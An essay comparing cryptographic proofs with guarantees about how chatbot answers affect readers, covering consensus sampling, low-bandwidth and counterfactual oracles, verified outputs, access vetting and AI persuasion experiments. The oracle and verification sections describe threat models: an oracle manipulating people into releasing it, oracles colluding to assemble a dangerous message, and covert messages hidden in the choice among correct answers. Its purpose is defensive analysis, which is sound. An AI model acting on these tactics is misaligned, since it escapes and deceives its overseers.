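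Kalai and colleagues prove that the combined system's probability of giving a harmful reply is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models. The developer doesn't need to define harm, because the limit holds whichever set of replies counts as harmful. They also note that the limit extends to any bounded measure of harm, so it covers every reader, provided that giving no answer counts as harmless. If $s$ is 2, $R$ is 10, and the two safest models would each harm a certain reader with probability 0.001, the combined system harms that reader with probability at most 0.01.

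When the models disagree, the method may not answer. Let $Z$ be the chance that a single round produces an answer. At $Z = 0.3$, ten rounds all fail about 3 per cent of the time. At $Z = 0.001$, which is possible for long replies that each model would word differently, they all fail 99 per cent of the time. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that always answers and tries to exclude models it identifies as unsafe. But a system that always answers, using only the models' probabilities for one prompt, cannot guarantee every reader a factor below $1/Z$, which is 1,000 in the second case.

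Consensus sampling is suited to guarding against hidden sabotage, such as a security hole that one corrupted model plants in a program. It does little for Ben, because every well-trained model would tell him that dizziness is a common side effect. The models agree, so he still gets the answer that misled him. Consensus sampling also applies its limit on harm to each prompt separately, so the harm it permits can build up over a conversation.

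### When the baseline is itself harmful

A relative guarantee permits as much harm as the baseline causes, and slightly more. Suppose old forum posts lead 10 per cent of patients like Ben to stop their tablets. A factor of 1.105 then allows a chatbot to do the same to 11 per cent of them, even if its developer could have prevented most of this with one extra sentence. Cohen quotes legal scholars who raise a similar objection to near access-freeness, arguing that someone who copied a poem cannot defend himself by showing that he would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. If a chatbot reaches ten times as many people as the forum did, total harm can rise tenfold while every reader's risk stays within the limit.

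Defenders can answer that the baseline should match the decision being made. Dora is deciding whether to hand over her record, so she should compare her risk with and without it. A regulator deciding whether to allow a chatbot at all should compare it with the forums, since a ban would send patients back to them. A developer choosing between two wordings should compare the answer with the better wording. On this view, someone who excuses a missing warning by comparing the answer with the forums has chosen the wrong baseline.

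The developer can also choose a demanding baseline, such as leaflets that pharmacists have written and tested on patients, and keep it fixed across releases. Cohen's copyright guarantee suggests how to turn the relative guarantee into an absolute one. It covers "blameless" users, who would be unlikely to copy a work using a model trained without it, and limits their probability of copying it with the real model. A medical version would cover everyone whose probability of harm from the leaflets is at most 0.5 per cent. If the chatbot stays within a factor of 1.105 of the leaflets, each of these people has a probability of harm from the chatbot of at most about 0.55 per cent.

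This reply has merit because the developer can study a fixed set of leaflets thoroughly, which is impossible for an open-ended class of readers. But a test on patients again gives an average, so it can't establish which individuals have a baseline risk below 0.5 per cent. Someone who would stop his tablets after reading any leaflet has a baseline risk of 100 per cent, so the relative guarantee holds for him even if the chatbot harms him every time.

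## The case for restricting who reads and what can be said

A guarantee that compares a chatbot with leaflets does not protect a patient who would stop taking his tablets after reading any leaflet. A developer who cannot predict what that patient will do can instead make a guarantee about the text itself, or about who receives it, and leave the reader's reaction out of the theorem.

Cryptographers already restrict what their proofs cover. Suppose the burglar who intercepted the family's encrypted message gives up on decrypting it and phones them, pretending to have a parcel to deliver. He asks when they will be in, and they tell him they are away until Sunday. He now knows what the ciphertext hid, but the proof that their encryption is secure remains true, because it concerns only what an attacker can compute from a ciphertext. A theorem that also covered the phone call would have needed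 a theory of how people are deceived. Researchers who later modelled people's mistakes in security protocols treated those mistakes as a separate problem and assumed the encryption was secure.

If AI researchers followed this example, they would guarantee only what is settled before anyone reacts, such as that a program meets its specification, that a reply comes from an approved list, or that no stranger has received it. Pharmacists, teachers and courts would deal with what people do next. The comparison is weak because the theorem gives people who encrypt a message what they want, which is text that strangers cannot read, but no theorem about text alone can guarantee that advice will do Anna good.

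### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, study oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. They worry that a very capable oracle could use its answers to manipulate people into giving it more control. They deliberately assume the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would lead to the oracle's release, the oracle can find that answer, and release earns the highest possible reward. Such an oracle will always choose that answer if it can.

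A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only yes and no. For more general questions, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter messages.

The length matters because each extra bit doubles the number of possible answers. There are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible 10-bit answers, and a reviewer who spent a minute on each would finish in about 17 hours. A 1,000-bit answer is only about 125 characters of ordinary text, roughly as long as the chatbot's advice about dizziness, but there are about $10^{301}$ possible answers of that length, far too many for anyone to review.

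A short list also limits how much harm a badly behaved system can do by choosing among the answers. If the list has $N$ answers and $h(y)$ is the harm that the answer $y$ does to some reader, then

$$\max_y h(y) \;\le\; \sum_y h(y) \;=\; N \times (\text{average harm over the list}).$$

If an answer picked at random from 1,024 would do this reader an expected harm of one in a million, the worst of them does at most 1,024 times that, or about one in a thousand. For 1,000-bit answers, the multiplier is 2^1000, so the limit is far above 1 and rules nothing out.

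Some useful services need to send only a few bits. A medical triage system might have four replies: call an ambulance, see a doctor today, see a doctor this week, or treat it at home. Anna and Ben would both be told to see a doctor this week, and Ben would have no phrase like "side effect" to misread. Carla would be safer too, if the system asked enough questions to flag her ulcer as a possibility.

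But a reviewer cannot judge an answer without its question. "Yes" is harmless if someone asks whether the library is open, but disastrous if Ben asks whether he should stop his tablets. If users can ask anything, the reviewer again has too many cases to check, so Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs also restrict the question. In one example, the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the implicit question is which company's shares will do best over the next week. In another, the oracle picks a research project from a list. Its users fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out than the random one.

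They also warn that an answer may cause the outcome it describes. For example, a share price can rise because an oracle predicted it would. They recommend questions for which announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

Answers that are safe separately can also be dangerous when combined. Suppose the designers trust no message longer than 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle can give only 32 answers, all of them reviewed, but together they can form 1,024 messages that nobody has reviewed. If the designers cannot check the first half until they have the second, the two oracles can each supply half of a dangerous message and share the reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke solve this by checking and rewarding each part before asking for the next. For the same reason, they require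 an oracle's reward to depend only on its current answer.

This precaution stops oracles from cooperating, but a user can still combine honest answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from about a million. A poisoner could ask about the plants in a garden one at a time. A long enough conversation with a low-bandwidth oracle conveys as much as a paragraph.

### Answers written as if nobody will read them

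Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can write at any length. It removes the reader from the oracle's incentives:

1. The oracle answers a question about some future quantity, such as a company's profit.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automated system waits for the real result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and only then do people see the answer.

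Only erased answers can earn a reward, and nobody reads those, so the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers. The reward follows a proper scoring rule, so the oracle does best by giving an honest estimate. One such rule subtracts the square of the error from the reward. If the profit is equally likely to be 10 or 20, the oracle does best by answering 15.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Predictions that the public saw were partly self-fulfilling. The actual profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure, so a company on course to make 6 would make 7.8 if the network predicted 6. With training, the network's error fell to zero for predictions that were erased before anyone read them, but not for published ones, because it was predicting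 what profits would be if nobody read the prediction.

The same gap would remain with Ben, because an oracle that gains nothing by misleading him could still write the accurate sentence that misled him. The design also works only for questions whose answers an automated system can mark later. For example, the oracle can give a useful answer about whether a treatment works only if somebody is prepared to test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs.

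### Answers that a machine can check

An answer that a machine can check can be long and come from an untrusted source. In guaranteed safe AI, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, every output has to pass a verifier before it affects the world. One application they propose is translating old C programs into Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to lack certain kinds of security flaw. The world model describes the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. Neither includes a reader, so the dispute over whether anyone can model people doesn't arise.

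Tests alone cannot give this assurance. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple distinguished code that passes tests from code that comes with a proof. A small trusted program, the kernel, checks each step of the proof. An AI can sometimes pass a set of tests by handling only the cases they contain, but a proof has to cover every case. As in a cryptographic reduction, the proof holds no matter who wrote the code or how.

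Engineers can apply the same idea to controllers, the programs that operate machinery. Suppose a controller halves the gap between a boiler's temperature and its target every minute. The square of the gap then falls to a quarter of its value each minute, so the gap can never grow. Such a steadily falling quantity, called a Lyapunov function, is a certificate that the controller is stable. For a neural network that runs a power grid, finding a certificate may be very hard, but checking one is much easier. Ammann wants AI systems to search for certificates and a small, trusted checker to verify them.

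The engineer may not have to prove that the main controller is safe. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a simple backup controller that takes over while it can still bring the system back to safety, as the fallback in Bajcsy and Fisac's safety filter does. This suits a boiler, which responds predictably to less heat, but no backup can make Ben forget what he has read.

Even a correct answer could carry a hidden message. If 1,024 programs meet the specification, an AI can convey 10 bits to an accomplice by choosing one of them. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. For example, the only prime factors of 77 are 7 and 11, so a system that must find them can only give them or decline, and that choice conveys at most one bit. When a task has many correct answers, the designers could instead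 limit how much information the choice can carry.

People play different roles in the other applications that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. An AI that allocates computing time in a data centre has to respect contracts and keep out unauthorised users. An AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA has to reject sequences that could help produce a pathogen, whatever the customer says they are for. Self-driving cars and household robots operate around people, but mainly have to avoid hitting them. There is a limit to how fast a pedestrian can run, but no comparable limit to what a reader may conclude from a sentence. The more ambitious proposals, such as medical advice and managing the climate, again depend on people to act on what the AI recommends.

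Prose has no equivalent of the kernel, the proof checker that can reject anything that arrives without a valid proof. A chatbot that followed that policy would have to withhold almost every ordinary sentence. Screening a chatbot's prompts and answers with a separate filter also has limits. Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under cryptographic assumptions, some language models have harmful uses that no efficient external filter can reliably block.

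### What ARIA's programme now pays for

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme now concentrates on outputs that machines can check. Its original aims included finding a way to use powerful AI that would be much less risky than general-purpose chat. According to Ammann's team, rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A restricted interface protects few people if anyone can get similar help elsewhere without restrictions.

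The team cancelled its plan to spend £18 million on specialised machine learning because it expected ordinary AI development to supply many of the same abilities. It put the money into tools for modelling and proof instead. It dropped a second round of projects on physical systems, although the existing projects could finish. The team on one of those projects interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients.

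Ammann's programme now funds eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections once ran over dedicated wires but now use the internet. ARIA has a further call for proposals open on a rolling basis, which it puts at £20 million, with roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team.

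Ammann's team explains that the call is for software whose main security properties have machine-checked proofs under clearly stated assumptions about attackers. A separate group then attacks each verified system, which is sensible because a proof doesn't cover attacks that its assumptions leave out. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its restrictions give it a precise statement of what each guarantee covers, which a general chatbot lacks.

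### Can vetting do the work of a key?

A developer who wants to keep the full range of answers can restrict the readers instead. An officer can read a message encrypted with a one-time pad because he has the key, which the enemy lacks. Age checks and professional licences might separate readers in a similar way.

Age checks are the most familiar example. In October 2025 Character Technologies, which had been sued over the death of a 14-year-old boy, announced that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Such a restriction makes sense if a harm falls mainly on children and adults lose little by proving their age. But any check makes mistakes. Suppose a service has 10 million users under 18 and 90 million adults, and its check classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It would admit 500,000 children and turn away 4.5 million adults. Even a check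 that made no mistakes would admit Ben, because he is an adult.

Professional access is narrower. A medical chatbot could answer only pharmacists, who would then advise Ben. They know what "side effect" means, they can ask about his heart, and they can see whether he has understood. Many countries handle strong medicines the same way, by requiring a prescription.

A developer could also reserve a model's most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of vetted testers, who would use them to find flaws in software.

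There is a good case for limiting who can read an AI's answers. A smaller group is less likely to include a rare kind of reader. If one person in ten million reacts dangerously to an answer, a group of 1,000 has about a one in 10,000 chance of including such a person, provided the group resembles the public in this respect. Vetted users also have something to lose, because the developer can record their requests, withdraw their access and report them to the police.

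Cybersecurity is also unusually well suited to this arrangement. If a tester leaks a flaw that the model found in one program, outsiders don't gain the ability to find flaws in others. The leaked information is worth little once the program's owner has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix, so a short head start for defenders can be enough. A head start wouldn't help in the same way with a list of deadly garden plants, because the plants stay deadly and the list applies to any garden.

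But vetting controls only who first receives an answer, whereas a ciphertext is useless without the key no matter how many times it is copied. If a vetted chemist copies an answer into an email, everyone who reads the email can use it. Encrypting the answer on its way to the chemist wouldn't prevent this, because the chemist has to decrypt it to use it.

Vetting also establishes who somebody is and perhaps what they have done, but not what they will do. A licence may show that a pharmacist passed her exams and has no criminal record. She could still become angry, need money or lose her laptop on a train. Suppose each vetted person has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking a dangerous answer during a year, independently of the others. With 100 people, the chance of at least one leak is

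$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%,$$

and with 10,000 people it is above 99.99 per cent. A cryptographer can make an attacker's search a thousand times longer by adding ten bits to a key. An employer who doubles the length of a background check has no reason to expect anything similar.

The comparison is a little unfair to vetting, since encryption can also fail when someone steals a key or a key-holder is careless. But encryption requires people only to protect the key, while vetted access requires them to handle every answer responsibly, including answers they have already read and can remember.

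### What a general assistant would give up

Anna's question about dizziness shows how much each restriction costs.

| Restriction | What Anna gets | What the developer can promise |
|---|---|---|
| A short reviewed list | Advice to see a doctor this week, with no explanation | Every reply is on the list |
| A counterfactual oracle | Perhaps a forecast of how long the dizziness will last | The system gains nothing by manipulating her |
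| Machine-checked output | No answer, since nobody can write the specification | Approved outputs meet their specification |
| An age check | The full answer, once she has proved her age | Most children cannot use the service |
| Professional access | An answer from her pharmacist, when one is free | The system replies only to accounts that have passed a check |

Most of these drawbacks are unacceptable in a general assistant, because people use it to ask about anything, in their own words, and get an explanation at once. A student who wants to know why the sky is blue needs an answer longer than 10 bits. Nobody can specify in advance what counts as a harmless explanation, and making students prove a professional need would exclude nearly all of them. Strict access rules also deter people with good reasons to remain anonymous, such as someone asking about an illness they have kept from their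 family.

The developer can still apply different restrictions to different requests. The assistant could require proofs for security-critical code, vet people who want help finding software flaws, and check users' ages before romantic role-play. The developer can describe the kind of request each rule covers, though somebody may disguise a forbidden request as an ordinary one. Ben doesn't need to disguise his question, because he is an adult asking about his own tablets, and a developer who refused him would also have to refuse Anna.

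## Can a limit on readers be tested like a cryptographic assumption?

A developer who lets a chatbot answer both Anna and Ben relies on an assumption about how people read, even if nobody has written it down. Relying on an unproven assumption isn't by itself a fault. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, yet encryption has relied on that assumption to protect people's bank details for decades.

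The main disagreement is over whether an assumption about readers could earn the kind of trust that cryptographic assumptions have. An optimist would treat it as an ordinary scientific claim, which people can state precisely, attack and gradually come to rely on. A sceptic such as Worden, who doubts that theories of human behaviour have clear limits of validity, would expect failed attacks to prove much less about people than about numbers. The answer depends on whether outsiders can try to refute the assumption, whether it holds for every reader in the class it covers, whether it stays true over time, and whether a designer can easily add a margin of safety.

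The comparison needs a definite claim about readers, which we can base on the rule about medicines from the candidate classes. Suppose a developer claims that an adult who has learned to ask a pharmacist before changing a medicine will skip the check at most 1 time in 200, whatever a chatbot writes in a conversation of up to 1,000 words. We can call this the pharmacist limit.

### Who can try to refute it

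Anyone with a computer can attack the assumption that factoring is hard. In 1991 RSA Laboratories published a list of large numbers, each the product of two primes, and challenged the public to factor them. In 2020 an international team factored one with 250 digits, or 829 bits, using about as much computation as one processor core could do in 2,700 years. A computer can check the answer in a moment by multiplying the two primes. Websites commonly use 2,048-bit numbers. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* describes rumours in November 2026 that an AI company had broken 2,048-bit RSA, but reports that nobody had found a practical break.

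Public attacks also expose bad assumptions. SIKE was a public-key system meant to resist quantum computers. Its underlying method dated from 2011, and on 5 July 2022 it advanced to the fourth round of NIST's competition for new standards. Later that month, Castryck and Decru broke it on an ordinary computer, using the method described in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (2023). Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported that their program recovered a key at the lowest proposed security level in less than an hour on one core. It solved a smaller challenge, for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, in less than five minutes.

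AI systems have made such attacks cheaper. HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents, had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. The attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover the smallest key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's developers withdrew it the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. PostQuantum's *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) notes that a separate team had used GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK with a different mathematical approach.

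Some attacks are much harder to check than others. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anybody can run the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic's model also found a faster attack on AES, the most widely used cipher, when it is weakened from 10 rounds of scrambling to 7. That attack needs the encryptions of $2^{105}$ messages chosen by the attacker, so nobody can run it, and two researchers spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was correct.

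The pharmacist limit would be harder to attack than any of these systems, because an attack on it needs people. Breaking a practice key hurts nobody, but a challenger who gets a real patient to stop a heart drug may kill him. Researchers would have to use a harmless substitute. They might give volunteers coloured sweets in place of tablets, with instructions about the dose and a pharmacist's telephone number. A challenger's chatbot would win whenever a volunteer changed the dose without ringing the pharmacist. This would be a fair test of forgetfulness but a poor test of what people do when they are dizzy and frightened.

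Experts may also disagree about whether a text was at fault, whereas anyone can check a proposed factorization by multiplying the primes. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies by the company's models to people in serious distress. They agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

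### What the persuasion experiments tested

Researchers have already run something like an open challenge, with political opinions in place of medicines. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 participants, that tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

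*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The researchers paid the debaters to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000.

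On average, the debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems moved them about 13 points more. Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by only about a point, which could have been chance. In a test with real money, professional fundraisers increased donations to a children's charity by 6.6 pence out of a £1 bonus, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

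The researchers attribute most of the difference to the number of checkable claims the AI made, about 37 per conversation. When they restricted the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters.

These results are evidence against one limit that a developer might have wanted to assume. The Bayesian reader was safe from most surprising falsehoods because she knew how likely the sender was to make a claim if it was false. Participants in the 2026 experiments seemed unable to judge this. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims also predicted changes of opinion about as well as accurate ones did.

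These experiments didn't test the pharmacist limit, since nobody in them had learned a rule and tried to keep it. A 13-point change in someone's view of a policy is also very different from a decision to stop a heart drug. But the experiments do show that outsiders can safely measure a limit on readers if the outcome is mild, and that paid experts are willing to compete.

### Every method and every reader

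Nobody can test every possible factoring algorithm, so the evidence that factoring is hard consists of failed attempts. According to Cryptography Engineering, even this evidence is thin for public-key systems, because too few people have studied the underlying problems, including the one behind RSA. An optimist about readers can fairly say that cryptographers, too, infer a general rule from a limited number of failed attacks.

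Cryptographers have a great advantage because the designer decides how to generate the keys and ciphertexts. In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, the receiver's published number was 77, and 24 was one of the numbers that stood for a 1. Multiplying 24 by a random square and taking the remainder after dividing by 77 gives another number that stands for a 1, such as 19 or 62. A solver can therefore turn any ciphertext into a random one with the same meaning. If a method worked on a fair share of random ciphertexts, it would work on all of them, so for a given key no group of ciphertexts is unusually weak. This argument doesn't carry over to readers, because no comparable operation turns Ben into a random reader.

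Keys can vary in strength when devices generate them badly. In 2012 Nadia Heninger and colleagues collected millions of public keys from across the internet and computed the private RSA keys of about 0.5 per cent of TLS servers. This was possible mostly because devices with poor randomness had chosen the same primes. The researchers looked for weak keys by examining every key they could reach. Looking for vulnerable readers in the same way would require exposing everyone to the danger.

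They must use a sample instead. Suppose 10,000 randomly chosen readers talk to a chatbot and none comes to harm. If a share $p$ of all readers would be harmed, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.0003.$$

So the test rules out rates above about 0.03 per cent, which is 360,000 people for a service with 1.2 billion weekly users. If a test of 30 million readers found no cases, the limit would fall to one in ten million, which still leaves up to 120 people. The calculation also assumes a random sample, but the participants in the persuasion experiments had all chosen to take part in online surveys.

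The pharmacist limit is even more demanding, because it requires each adult to have at most a 1 in 200 chance of skipping the check. A sample in which nobody skips the check gives a limit only for the average adult. To establish the same limit for one particular adult, researchers would have to watch her do the check about 600 times in a row, and the result might not hold the next time, when she could be tired or upset.

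Vulnerable readers are too common to exclude from the class as merely theoretical. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 1.2 billion weekly users, those shares would be 840,000 and 1.8 million people.

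The figures do not show that the chatbot harmed anyone. Mental distress exists in every population, and many of these people may have been in distress before they used it. OpenAI also warns that its methods produce false positives. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 5,000 would add 0.02 percentage points to the reported rate. But a guarantee for all users has to cover people in crisis, and the 10,000 volunteers probably include few of them.

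A random sample is also poor at finding text that harms only one particular reader. Suppose each person would be harmed by exactly one of a million possible texts, and that text is different for everyone. If researchers give each of 10,000 volunteers one text at random, the chance that at least one volunteer receives the text that would harm them is about 1 per cent, so the researchers will almost certainly find nothing. Yet a chatbot that could work out which text would harm which reader could harm every one of them.

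In the 2025 persuasion study, tailoring messages to individuals mattered less than training and instructions, which is somewhat reassuring. But that result concerns average changes in political opinion, so it doesn't rule out a large effect on a few people. To test the pharmacist limit properly, challengers would need to learn about each volunteer before choosing what to write. They would then search through texts much as cryptanalysts search through algorithms, and would have to repeat the search for each kind of reader.

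### How long an assumption lasts

The difficulty of factoring a number is a fixed mathematical fact, but people may find a faster method or build a better machine, so estimates of what an attack requires can change greatly. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take a quantum computer eight hours with 20 million physical qubits, the machine's error-prone basic units. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) lowered the estimate to less than a million qubits, working for less than a week.

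Later estimates are lower still, but they depend on hardware that may be harder to build. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (March 2026) discusses the "Pinnacle" design, which would need fewer than 100,000 qubits and almost a month. Each qubit would have to connect to ten others, and the error-correcting codes have been simulated only a little. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days, using qubits designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error. This assumes that the suppressed errors occur about once a century in each qubit. If they occur about once an hour, the estimate rises to about 45,000 qubits.

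AI has also contributed to this decline. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, used language models to search for a more efficient quantum program. Their best designs need up to 78.6 per cent fewer of the most resource-intensive operations than Gidney's version. Nobody has yet built a machine that could run any of these programs, but RSA's users can no longer count on having decades to replace it.

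NIST prepared for this by choosing three new standards in 2024: ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA (Information Age, *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*). ML-KEM is already in Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Both use lattices with extra algebraic structure to save time and space.

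On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which includes academic cryptographers who saw the results in advance, found no practical danger. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), breaking even the smallest keys this way would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. The algorithm matters because, for much larger lattices of the same kind, the attacker's work grows far more slowly than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects somebody to improve it soon. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time and use OpenAI's refutation of a well-known conjecture in complexity theory.

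A limit on readers can fail without anyone making a new discovery, because readers and the systems that write to them both change. Hackenburg and colleagues recall in the 2026 paper that early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average. In their attitude experiments, none of 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI's. A developer could learn little about what these systems could do from a limit that researchers had established with human persuaders or with models from a few years earlier.

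Readers might also become more resistant as they get used to chatbots. There is little sign of this so far, and labelling messages as AI-generated has not reduced their effect in experiments. But when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading offers less protection against false beliefs about a medicine, since being wrong for one evening can be enough to cause harm.

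The reader limit has one advantage over a cryptographic assumption, because it only has to hold when people read the answers. A spy can record a message today and decrypt it in 2040, so encryption must withstand attacks invented years later. If the pharmacist limit fails for a new chatbot in 2030, the answers that people read safely in 2026 will still have done no harm.

### The price of a larger margin

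A designer who is unsure about an assumption can try to leave room for error. In cryptography, adding a few key bits does this with little extra computation, but only while the best attack remains a search through the keys or something nearly as slow.

SIKE's lowest security level was supposed to be about as hard to break as a cipher with a 128-bit key, and its highest about as hard as one with a 256-bit key. Trying keys one by one would take $2^{128}$ times as long against the 256-bit cipher as against the 128-bit one. According to Sutherland's figures, Castryck and Decru's program breaks the lowest level in less than an hour and the highest in about 20 hours, so using the highest level instead of the lowest delays the attacker by less than a day.

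HAWK is an intermediate case. The attack on it still takes exponential time, so doubling the key length would restore the intended security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and according to Cryptography Engineering, longer keys would have left little reason to use it. Lengthening RSA keys won't help much against quantum computers, because doubling the length multiplies the work of factoring by only about eight.

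When longer keys don't help, designers can combine two systems so that an attacker has to break both. CIRG encourages such hybrids if the two systems depend on different mathematical problems. It also recommends designing software so that its owners can quickly replace a broken system.

Developers can add margin for readers too, though on present evidence it helps less than it does in cryptography. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers cut the AI's replies from an average of 294 words to 55 and made it wait about a minute and a half before each one. This reduced its effect on opinions from about 14 points to about 10. OpenAI reports that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65 per cent in conversations about severe mental illness. The rate fell by a factor of nearly three, but it doesn't measure how many people came to less harm.

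The nearest equivalent to a hybrid is a second human check. If one pharmacist approves a dangerous change once in 200 cases, two who err independently would both approve it once in 40,000. But the two may make the same mistake if they work from the same incomplete list of Ben's medicines. Every patient would also have to wait for both pharmacists, whereas ten extra bits in a key cause no noticeable delay. A second check also doesn't help patients who never ask a pharmacist.

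### What cryptographic proofs leave out

Cryptographers have disagreed about how much their proofs are worth. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which first appeared in 2004, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes complained that the phrase overstates what the proofs guarantee. A reduction may be so loose that it guarantees almost nothing for keys of the length people use, and the proof may contain a mistake. One of their examples was OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption. Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published it in 1994, and many people took their proof to cover attackers who can have other ciphertexts decrypted. In 2001 Victor Shoup showed that the argument had a gap.

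The theorist Oded Goldreich replied in 2006 that Koblitz and Menezes had misunderstood what theoretical research in cryptography does. The OAEP case partly supports both sides. The mistake lasted for years in a method companies had adopted, but Shoup could find it because the claim and the argument were written down precisely. Other researchers soon proved OAEP secure when used with RSA.

The same argument continues over lattices. In June 2026 somebody defended using ML-KEM without an older system alongside it, partly because of a theorem that connects breaking random keys with solving the hardest cases of a lattice problem. The defender conceded that the theorem concerns growth at large sizes. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) attacked such arguments as marketing. Five months later, Anthropic's algorithm did not break ML-KEM, but it gave people another reason to want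 a second system alongside it.

Attackers can also exploit how a scheme is programmed, without breaking its mathematics. Shortly before ML-KEM became a standard, researchers found that several programs for it, including the official reference code, used a division whose running time varied slightly with secret numbers on some processors. By measuring those times, they recovered secret keys in minutes or hours on small devices. The flaw, called KyberSlash, didn't contradict any theorem about ML-KEM, because the theorems don't cover how long a program takes to run. Programmers fixed it by replacing the division with multiplication and other steps whose timing doesn't depend on the secret.

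Defenders of cryptography can say that programmers can test for such failures, which have known causes. For readers, the theorem usually leaves out the part that matters, and no programmer can replace the step in which Ben reads the answer.

### What would change people's minds

A sceptic should take a limit on readers more seriously if it survived repeated attempts to break it. The developer would publish the limit as a number, offer prizes for breaking it, and let challengers study each volunteer before choosing the text that volunteer would read. The volunteers would have to include people surveys usually miss, and doctors would have to be ready to step in.

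The developer would then repeat the challenge with each new model. Cryptographers have begun to run a similar test to measure the attackers. *CryptanalysisBench*, described in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), tests how well language models can find attacks on a series of older ciphers, so researchers can track progress from one model to the next. If the pharmacist limit still held after models had become much more persuasive over several years, that would be better evidence for it than any single trial.

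Failed attacks would need as much publicity as successful ones. CIRG asks AI companies to reveal which systems resisted their attacks and how much effort they spent on each, because otherwise people can't tell an assumption that has survived serious attacks from one that nobody has seriously attacked. The same request makes sense for attacks on readers.

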